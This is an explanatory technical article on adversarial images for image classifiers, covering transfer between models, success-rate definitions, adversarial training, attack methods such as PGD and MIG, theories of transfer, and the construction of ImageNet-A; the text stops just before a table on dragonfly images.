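# How natural adversarial images and pixel-bounded perturbations differ in transfer between image classifiers

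## Adversarial images, transfer between models and adversarial training

An adversarial image makes an image classifier give a wrong answer even though a person can clearly see what the image shows. There are three common ways to get one. An attacker can change a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice. A researcher can search unaltered photographs for ones that a model gets wrong. Or someone can use a generative model, a program that produces pictures, for example from text, to create a new image or rework an old one until the classifier errs. An image found with one classifier often fools others too, which is called transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a deployed model can develop attacks on a public one. It also matters for understanding the models, since an error that many of them share is unlikely to be an accident of one network.

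Collins, French and colleagues (2025) report in *NatADiff* that images they generated to resemble natural errors transfer far better than small pixel changes do. Judging such a comparison requires clear definitions, especially of what "success rate" measures.

### What an ImageNet classifier computes

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier for it assigns each image to one of 1,000 object categories. The input is a grid of numbers with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier outputs a score for each category, and its prediction is the category with the highest score.

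Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower a loss, which is small when the true class scores high and large when it does not. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 150,528 values would raise the loss. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute this gradient, and most attacks use it.

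Studies of transfer often use two families of classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so each number in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these local results over increasingly wide regions. ResNet-50 stacks 50 layers this way, with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 of them) and turns each patch into a vector. It then applies attention, an operation that mixes information between patches with weights computed from their content. In the standard design, any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. The two families can therefore give the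 same answer on a clean photograph through quite different computations, and their pixel gradients may not be similar.

### Three sets of adversarial image

Collins and colleagues formally define three kinds of adversarial image. Let f be the classifier and O an oracle, an ideal human observer who always names the image correctly. Let δ be a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ its size, and ε the budget, the largest size allowed.

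- The unconstrained set holds every allowable image x for which f(x) ≠ O(x).
- The pixel-bounded set holds every image x + δ for which x is a natural image, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ).
- The natural set holds every natural image x for which f(x) ≠ O(x).

Natural adversarial images are a subset of pixel-bounded adversarial images, which are in turn a subset of unconstrained ones. The budget limits how large the change δ can be but sets no minimum, so δ may be zero. An unmodified photograph that the classifier gets wrong therefore meets the definition of a pixel-bounded adversarial image.

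This nesting depends on how the definitions are written. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the unconstrained kind as "unrestricted adversarial examples". Its definition of the bounded kind also requires that the classifier gets the starting image right. An unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong then qualifies only if a correctly classified test image of the same class lies within the perturbation budget of it, which would be rare for ordinary photographs. This condition is closer to what attackers do, but neither version defines natural adversarial examples by a special intrinsic property.

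Adversarial images can usefully be grouped by how they are found. A pixel-bounded attack starts with a photograph that the model classifies correctly and searches small changes to its pixels, usually guided by the model's own gradient. Selection, also called adversarial filtration, starts with a collection of photographs and discards those the model classifies correctly. Generation searches the images that a generative model can produce, with no limit on pixel changes. Each method can find only certain errors, and the definitions do not determine which of those errors other models will share.

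A small enough perturbation budget also removes the need to check labels, because the changed image keeps the label of the original photograph. Without a budget, someone has to look at the image, so Song and colleagues hired crowd workers to label theirs.

### How far apart two images are

A norm expresses the size of a change δ, which is a list of 150,528 numbers, as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

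The L∞ and L2 sizes of a change can differ greatly. If an attack moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ size is 8/255 and the L2 size is 0.031 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. If half the values instead move by 0.3, as might happen if the same object stood in front of a new background, the L∞ size is 0.3, nearly ten times the previous one, and the L2 size is about 82. A person might not notice the first change at all but would call the second picture a different photograph of the same thing. A change of 0.3 to a single value has an L2 size of only 0.3 but exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255.

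Most work on ImageNet sets the budget in L∞, written as 8/255 or 8 depending on whether the pixel values are rescaled. The usual budget in transfer studies is 16/255, according to Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Their benchmark shrinks its 299×299 images to 224×224 before attacking them. Resizing does not affect an L∞ budget, but it changes L2 sizes. A change of 8/255 everywhere in a 299×299 image has an L2 size of about 16.2. Keeping a change within a budget also does not guarantee that people can still recognize the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image uniformly grey.

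### Counting transfer

The surrogate is the model used to make or select adversarial images, and the victim is the model used to test them. The test is white-box if both are the same model, and an image transfers if a different victim also misclassifies it. For photographs collected by adversarial filtration, such as those in the ImageNet-A test set, the white-box success rate is 100% by construction.

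Attack success rate, in the plainest sense, is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Collins and colleagues use it this way, and they count any wrong answer as a success even when the attack aimed at one particular wrong class. So does the benchmark with the 16/255 budget. Other authors narrow the pool of images first:

- Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" that counts only images which have already fooled the surrogate.
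- *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.
- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, keep only images that every model under comparison gets right beforehand, so that errors which were there already do not pass for attack success.

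These choices matter. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked one copy of Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on another copy, trained from a different random start. They reported one rate over all 1,000 images and another over only the images that the attacked copy classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. Inception-v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet validation images, and subtracting that figure gives the last column.

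| Attack on the surrogate | Victim's error, images that fooled the surrogate | Victim's error, all images | All images, minus clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 56% | 52% | about 30 points |
| Many small steps away from the true class | 46% | 51% | about 29 points |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% | about 10 points |

By the restricted count, the one-step attack transfers more than four times as well as the attack on the least likely class. Over all images, the ratio is only about 1.6, although the attacks and models are the same. The rate for the least-likely-class attack rises from 13% to 32% largely because the count over all images includes errors the victim makes without any attack. The rate for the one-step attack falls slightly because it often fails on its own surrogate, and the restricted count excludes those failures.

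The base rate is the share of comparable images that the victim misclassifies when there is no attack, and excess error is the attack success rate minus the base rate. For pixel-bounded attacks, where every adversarial image has a clean original, discarding the images whose originals the victim already misclassifies would serve a similar purpose. This does not work for unmodified photographs or images generated from scratch, because they have no original on which to check the victim. Excess error can be computed in all these cases, given a fair set of comparable images, such as ordinary photographs of the same classes for unmodified photographs, and images from the same generator with the adversarial guidance switched off for generated ones.

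Collins and colleagues report clean error rates alongside their attack results, ranging from 2.9% for ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, to 10.9% for ViT-H, a large vision transformer. These rates come from the photographs that the image-altering attacks started from, so they are a proper base rate for those attacks. They are much less informative about images synthesised from scratch, which may be harder or easier to classify for reasons unrelated to an attack.

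Excess error does not distinguish between an attack direction that two models share and general damage to the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation of 16/255 can disrupt enough of the image to lower accuracy across many models that have no vulnerability in common, so they treat 4/255 as their main budget.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against pixel-bounded perturbations. During training, the procedure keeps making fresh adversarial images against the current state of the model and trains the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

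min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x an image, y its true class, L the loss, and E the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If this average worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on images like those it was trained on.

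Minimising this objective gives no assurance about images outside the perturbation budget. The picture with the new background is one of these, since its L∞ distance from the original is 0.3, far more than the budget of 8/255.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. Single-step training computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A common variant steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Multi-step training, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the result back into the budget each time. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

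Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes less computation than training with multi-step attacks, but it can fail badly. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on ImageNet with single-step adversarial images. Against single-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained model scored 74.5%, a few points below its accuracy on clean photographs, while the standard model scored 27.2%. Against a multi-step attack with the same budget, the two models scored 3.0% and 1.8%. When they trained with the version of the single-step attack that uses the true label, accuracy was higher on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%), evidently because the model had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

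*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how single-step adversarial training can leave a model vulnerable. A model can lower its training loss either by resisting perturbations in general or by making its loss surface so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient no longer gives a useful attack direction. In the second case, single-step attacks fail but better attacks can still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the Inception-v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. The average cosine similarity between its single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a standard Inception-v3 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). They addressed the problem by adding perturbations made on other, fixed models, because the model being trained cannot influence the strength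 of those perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues accepted the extra computation that more steps require. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they trained with seven steps and a budget of 8/255. The model kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack and reached 87.3% on clean images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first such run on ImageNet, again with Inception-v3, which used 53 machines with one graphics processor each. A later method, "free" adversarial training, reduces the computation. It passes over each batch of images several times and uses every backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it to train 36 architectures in *Defense That Attacks*.

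Single-step training has improved considerably since 2016. *SORA* (2026) describes its characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attack drops to 0% within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. Several methods now avoid this collapse, some simply by adding random noise before the gradient step. Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, the best of the single-step methods kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard suite of attacks, after about 2,600 seconds of training. Multi-step training with weight averaging, which smooths the parameters during training, reached 50.5% in about 7,000 seconds. The largest dataset tested was Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so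 the result may not carry over to classifiers trained on all 1,000 classes. The newer methods also do not make the older single-step ImageNet models more robust, although those models are labelled "adversarially trained" just as the multi-step ones are.

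## How pixel-bounded perturbations are made and when they transfer

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual attack on finished classifiers as well as the engine of multi-step adversarial training. Given a photograph x with true class y, it starts at x, or at a random point within the budget around x, and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) )

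Here f is the surrogate, and each step recomputes the gradient at the current image x_t. The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit on the last step, while one whose gradient changes sign at every step ends where it began. To target a particular class, the attacker computes the loss for that class instead and subtracts the step.

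PGD can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or a gradient close to zero, and the model then looks more robust than it is. AutoAttack guards against this by running four attacks in sequence. As Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, describe it, each attack receives only the images that the previous ones failed to break. The sequence opens with two versions of PGD that need no hand-set step size. One of them uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score gaps:

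(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged but can shrink the cross-entropy gradient almost to zero. The next attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The last, Square, alters random square patches, keeps the changes that help and needs no gradient.

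AutoAttack therefore gives a stricter measure of white-box error. But none of its component attacks selects for perturbations that would also fool a second model, and a stronger attack on one model can reduce transfer.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

PGD adjusts all 150,528 values of a perturbation against a single surrogate model, so it can overfit to that model, much as a large network overfits when trained on very little data. The resulting perturbation exploits both weaknesses that other classifiers share and quirks of the surrogate's loss surface. Running more steps exploits more of both, but only the effect of the shared weaknesses transfers to other classifiers.

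Taking more gradient steps can make an attack succeed more often on the surrogate but less often on other models. In their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. A single gradient step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, Inception-v3 on 32.8% and a vision transformer (ViT) on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6%, but Inception-v3 on only 17.7% and the ViT on 7.5%.

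By contrast, when Kurakin and colleagues transferred attacks between two copies of Inception-v3, taking one step or many steps away from the true class caused almost the same error in the victim model over all images. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but their results suggest that much of what the extra steps exploit is specific to the architecture rather than to one training run.

Wang, Ge and colleagues do not report clean error rates for these results, so a success rate as low as 7.5% is hard to interpret. An attack seldom makes a model more accurate, so the ViT's clean error on these images is probably not much above 7.5%, and Inception-v3's is probably not much above 17.7%. The ten-step attack may have added very little to the errors the ViT would have made anyway. Because the ViT's clean error is probably so low, most of the errors are due to the attack when the success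 rate on the ViT is 50% or 90%.

### Methods that raise transfer

Researchers have proposed well over a hundred remedies for this overfitting. The table shows some of the benchmark's results, all at 16/255. Swin is a transformer that confines attention to local windows, so it resembles a convolutional network somewhat more than the plain ViT does.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
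|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Integrated gradients (MIG) | 100.0% | 52.1% | 44.3% | 24.8% |
| Intermediate features (FIA) | 98.0% | 40.2% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| Intermediate features (BFA) | 98.4% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 52.7% |
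| Ensemble of four convolutional networks | 99.4% | 99.5% (also a surrogate) | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| Randomly perturbed transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Momentum is the simplest change, and most later methods include it. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

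g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The factor μ, often set to 1, controls how much of the gradient accumulated over earlier steps is kept. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every step's gradient equal weight. Directions that persist across steps add up, while those that reverse from one step to the next cancel out. Adding momentum in this way roughly doubles success on both Inception-v3 and the ViT compared with plain steps.

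MEF takes the same concern further by looking for a region where the loss stays high in every direction, instead of a sharp peak. The reasoning is that another model's loss surface will not line up exactly with the surrogate's, and a slight misalignment would move the image off a sharp peak but leave it inside a broad plateau.

Random transformations attack the surrogate through altered copies of the image. Gu and colleagues write the aim as

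max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_T [ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ]

where T is a random transformation and E_T the average over such transformations. In DIM, T resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size, with some probability p at each step. Other versions shift the image, dim it, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it. A perturbation that survives all this cannot depend on exactly how the surrogate responds to one exact grid of pixels.

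Transfer depends on which transformations the attacker picks, and those that deform the image more freely do not always help more. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked ResNet-50 and tested on ConViT, a transformer with a built-in bias towards local patterns. Momentum alone succeeded on 13.7% of images. Random changes of perspective, as if the camera had moved, raised this to 49.3%, while elastic warping, which can deform the image far more freely, reached only 23.0%. Liang and colleagues conjecture that unconstrained warping breaks up the object's geometry, making the gradient less stable. A transformation's effect also depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing raised success on a ViT from 34.4% to 50.4% with a standard surrogate, but lowered it with surrogates adversarially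 trained at budgets of 2/255 or more.

The momentum integrated gradients attack, MIG, borrows a tool that researchers developed for explaining predictions. Integrated gradients assign each pixel value i a share of the output by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image b, normally all black, to the image itself:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − b_i) · (1/s) · Σ_{k=1…s} ∂F(b + (k/s)(x − b)) / ∂x_i

F is the quantity under study, such as the loss in an attack, and s is the number of brightness levels along the path. MIG replaces the ordinary gradient in the momentum formula with IG and is otherwise the same. Awad and colleagues used 20 brightness levels and found that MIG took about seven times as long as PGD with 20 steps.

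The explanation given for MIG's success across architectures, a property called implementation invariance, seems doubtful. The property guarantees that two networks receive the same attributions if they compute the same function on every input, and a ResNet and a ViT do not. A simpler explanation is that MIG mostly averages gradients over darkened copies of the image, as the earlier scale-invariant attack does. With a black baseline, the other factor in MIG, x_i − b_i, is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of a gradient. In the benchmark, the two attacks differ by no more than 1.2 points on any of the eight standard classifiers. MIG does reliably beat plain momentum, though. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports 52.2% against 36.8% on Inception-v3 with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, and 21.8% against 17.4% on a small ViT.

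Feature attacks target a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final scores, based on the idea that different classifiers have more in common in their middle layers. FIA makes many copies of the photograph with random pixels masked out, computes the gradient of the true class's score with respect to one layer's features for each copy, and averages these gradients. The average gives each feature a weight, which is large if the feature supports the true class whichever pixels are missing. The attack then changes the image to reduce the weighted sum of the features.

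*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) introduces SAFER, which changes how such an attack computes the weights. SAFER first swaps about a tenth of the image's blocks for blocks from photographs of other categories, which disturbs the visible content. It then converts the image to frequencies, adds a rotated copy of the spectrum at reduced strength, and converts it back, which disturbs fine texture and edges. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, block swapping alone raised average success on other networks by 16.3 points over momentum, and frequency mixing alone by 32.6. The larger gain from frequency mixing fits the common finding that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture.

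In their experiments, success rose with the depth of the chosen layer up to the middle of Inception-v3 and then fell clearly, as one would expect if the late layers are more specific to the model. This sensitivity to the choice of layer may be why FIA does so poorly from ResNet-50 in the benchmark, where it fools the ViT less often than plain momentum does.

An ensemble attack averages the losses or scores of several surrogates and perturbs the image against all of them, so a direction that works on only one surrogate contributes little. In the benchmark, going from ResNet-50 alone to four convolutional networks raised success from 14.5% to 32.2% on the ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success rises regularly with the number of surrogates, although with few surrogates the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker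 chooses. Ensembles do not remove the difference between architectures. The method of *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), with four transformers as surrogates, came close to 100% success on other transformers in its strongest form but averaged 88.3% on models of a different structure.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer gradient attacks do no better than an older one when both run under the same settings, which suggests that some of the published progress came from weak comparisons. The best methods also need a lot of computation because they compute many gradients for every step. Depending on the method, pixel-bounded attacks from ResNet-50 at 16/255 have success rates from 7.5% to 90.6% on the same ViT. Any comparison between pixel-bounded perturbations and another kind of adversarial image therefore needs to specify the attack used. Plain PGD is close to the weakest choice available.

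### The effect of the budget

A larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack on any one model is at least as strong. Transfer might not improve, because the attacker could use the extra budget to exploit features specific to the surrogate model. Researchers still expect transfer to increase with the budget in practice.

Luo and colleagues worked at the usual 16/255 throughout. Their results for images made on Inception-v3 and tested on five transformers are as follows.

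| Attack | DeiT-B | CaiT-S | PiT-B | Swin-T | Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 13.0% | 13.9% | 17.0% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| FIA | 34.6% | 37.8% | 37.4% | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| SAFER | 43.8% | 46.0% | 46.8% | 59.0% | 59.5% |

At a fixed budget, the choice of method changes the success rate by a factor of about three. The two models that are easiest to fool, Swin-T and Visformer-S, are also the two that build in most of the locality of a convolutional network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports another set of measurements from Inception-v3. Against a ViT, momentum succeeds 33.5% of the time and the paper's best attack 54.0%. Against a Swin transformer, the rates are 24.8% and 45.8%. The gains are similar but the starting rates differ, so comparing attacks within one experiment is safer than comparing them across several.

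Luo and colleagues tested only one value of ε, so their results don't show how steeply success rises with it. Existing sweeps over ε come from other settings, and their results disagree. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that alters the image before a ViT classifies it, and tests it with PGD images made without knowledge of the defence. Error rose gradually, from about 24% at 2/255 to 32% at 8/255 and 41% at 20/255. This measures transfer to a model with a defence that the attack didn't account for, not transfer between architectures.

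Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested purifiers, defences that use a generative model to clean an image before classification. With a pixel bound of 16/255, their untargeted attack succeeded on every image against every purifier setting they evaluated. Such uniform results can't be used to compare defences, which is another reason they prefer 4/255.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that success barely changed with budget in medical imaging. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on unseen convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on unseen transformers. The paper's conclusion that the size of a perturbation and its success are largely separate goes too far, because with a budget of zero the victim makes only its ordinary errors. If success is already at 75% or 90% by 2/255, then either the whole rise happened below the smallest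 budget tested or the victims were making many errors before the attack. The flat curve may reflect where the sweep started more than the effect of budgets in general. It also offers little guidance for ImageNet, where momentum attacks at 16/255 often have low success against transformers.

### Why bounded perturbations transfer at all

Overfitting explains why transfer is incomplete, but not why two separately trained networks share any of these weaknesses. A good explanation must account for at least two observations.

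Transfer weakens between unlike architectures but does not disappear. Awad and colleagues report clean accuracy, so we can subtract the error on clean images from their results. Images made with MIG on a standard DenseNet121, a convolutional network, raised the error of the larger DenseNet201 by 66 percentage points and that of ViT-Base by 31. Images made on the small ViT-Tiny raised the error of ViT-Base by 50 points and that of DenseNet201 by 41.

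Victim models sometimes predict the specific wrong class the attacker chose. In the targeted half of the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an attack that selects a combination of transformations at each step made Inception-v3 predict the target class on 79.4% of images and the ViT on 41.5%. With 1,000 classes, a random error would almost never match the target. Targeted transfer depends on the attack, however. Another method had a 100% success rate on ResNet-50 itself but made the ViT predict the target class on only 0.9% of images.

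**Ordinary test error close to the image.** The most economical account starts from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier and add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

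d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In an image of 3,072 values, however, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. An error rate of one in a hundred at distance 5.54 thus implies an error more than twenty times closer. Nothing about the classifier has to be strange for this to happen. It follows from the geometry of high dimensions, where nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any plane through its centre.

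Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including an Inception-v3 trained with noise, came close to this relationship. A related theorem, which does not assume linearity, shows that for a given error rate in noise, the typical noisy image is furthest from an error when the boundary is flat.

This convincingly explains why adversarial perturbations exist, but it doesn't fully explain transfer, because the formula contains a distance and no direction. Suppose two classifiers each have a flat boundary at distance 0.23 from the image, but the boundaries face in unrelated directions. In 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/388. A perturbation made against the first classifier that uses the full 16/255 everywhere has an L2 size of about 24, so it would move the image only about 0.06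 towards the second boundary, which is too little to transfer.

Very slight agreement would be enough, though. The same perturbation crosses the second boundary once the cosine reaches about 0.01, or about 0.04 with a budget of 4/255. In this simplified picture, a larger budget raises transfer because the two models' boundaries don't need to agree as much, and perturbations transfer less between different architectures because their boundaries agree less. The picture doesn't explain why the boundaries agree at all.

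Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. Classifiers are trained only on that part, so their outputs are more or less arbitrary when a perturbation moves an image outside it. Lorenz and colleagues tested whether attacked images do leave it. They used a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images, to convert each image to noise and then back into an image. After this round trip, a simple classifier could tell attacked images from clean ones and could often identify which attack had been used.

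So attacked images do carry a trace that a model of natural images can reveal, but that trace may not cause the error. Random noise also moves an image away from the natural set. In the worked example above, it moves the image more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error, yet fools the classifier only once in a hundred tries. The direction of the change matters much more than the distance.

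On its own, the off-manifold account predicts weak transfer between unlike architectures, because training doesn't require a convolutional network and a transformer to produce similar outputs outside the data. To explain strong transfer, it must also assume that the two extrapolate in similar ways. One method in the benchmark gives this assumption some support. It fine-tunes ResNet-50 to make its gradient match the direction in which images of each class become more or less likely. Perturbations made on the adjusted model fooled the ViT on 75.3% of images. The support is uneven, though, because a related method that aims for a similar alignment without retraining fooled it on only 19.5%. The account also doesn't explain why unmodified photographs fool classifiers, because those belong to the natural set by definition.

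**Interference between features stored together.** Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. It can do so if few features are active at once, but their directions then have to overlap. The network learns to suppress the small false activations that result. An attacker can defeat this by switching on many overlapping features slightly. If m features each have overlap ε_i with the target feature, and the attacker activates each by δ_i, the target receives

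Σ_{i=1…m} δ_i · ε_i

Here ε_i is an overlap, not a perturbation budget. Terms that are negligible individually may add up to a significant sum. For example, 500 features, each with an overlap of 0.05 and an activation of 0.02, would together add 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect, because nobody yet has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features, and found that these reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained models more accurately. This suggests that those models have less superposition, but reconstruction accuracy is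 only an indirect measure of it.

Transfer depends on whether separately trained models pack their features in the same way. If the arrangement varies by chance between training runs, the sum above will be large in the surrogate and close to zero in the victim. If it follows from which features occur together in the data, interference should transfer, though presumably less well to an architecture with different layers and widths. In the toy models, pairs trained at the same sparsity, one with adversarial training and one without, ended up with very similar arrangements. This is some evidence for a common pattern, but it does not cover different architectures.

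However, they also found that in the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while one-step images activated only 1.02 times as many. Yet in the benchmark, the one-step attack transferred better than the plain ten-step attack. These results come from different models and settings, but we would expect them if much of the interference that PGD exploits in deep layers is specific to the surrogate. In that case, superposition may explain overfitting to the surrogate better than it explains transfer.

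Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns that predict the class but that people do not use. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, are faint enough for a small perturbation to reverse. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using them. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will both learn them, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

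They tested this directly in their best-known experiment. They took training images, perturbed each one towards another class within a small budget, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. Yet a new network trained on it scored far above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Since the visible content of the training images was paired with the wrong labels, the useful information must have been in the perturbations. They also found that the surrogate's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from such images.

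The journal *Distill* published several replies. Wallace showed that a network can also learn something useful from unperturbed images labelled with another model's mistakes, so part of the effect may be one model copying another's behaviour through its errors. Goh found that features visible to people leaked into one version of the experiment, but not a second, and explained some of the first version's result. Nakkiran showed that some adversarial perturbations are just defects of one model. He constructed perturbations that fool the surrogate they were made on but hardly transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

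Nakkiran's result limits the account without refuting it. If the features are in the data, any architecture that can learn them should be vulnerable, and architectures that favour different features should share only some weaknesses. This matches the weaker but still substantial transfer between DenseNet and ViT. The account can also explain targeted transfer, which the other accounts do not predict without extra assumptions. A perturbation that adds real evidence for "cat" should make other models classify the image as "cat", not just as something other than "dog". The account also fits the success of methods that average over transformations, surrogates or steps, if the part of the perturbation that survives averaging is mostly what other models have also learned. Plain PGD, which succeeds 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 and 7.5% on the ViT, would then mainly be finding defects of the kind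 that Nakkiran built on purpose.

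## Unmodified photographs that fool many classifiers

Some ordinary photographs fool many classifiers, even though their pixels were not tuned to fool any of them. By contrast, a pixel attack can tune 150,528 values to fool one network and still fail on most others. The best-known collection of such photographs is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered images that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered for *Natural Adversarial Examples* because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. DenseNet-121 was not used to select them, but it also misclassifies about 98% of them. How to interpret that figure depends a good deal on how the photographs were selected.

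### How ImageNet-A was built

Hendrycks and colleagues started with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing one with another would be a serious mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than taking one breed of terrier for a similar one. They left out classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as valleys, and classes that tend to appear together, such as bees and honeycombs. Then they downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife, because filtering ImageNet's own test photographs would have left some classes with none.

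The first round of filtering used two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One had further training on the 200 classes alone. The other kept its 1,000 outputs, but the filter used only the relevant 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, and the filter removed the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. It also removed near misses, where either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence.

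In a second round, Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 images of each confusion, because some, such as the one between Persian cat and lynx, recurred often. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list went through the shortlist over several months and picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The numbers for dragonflies fell as follows.

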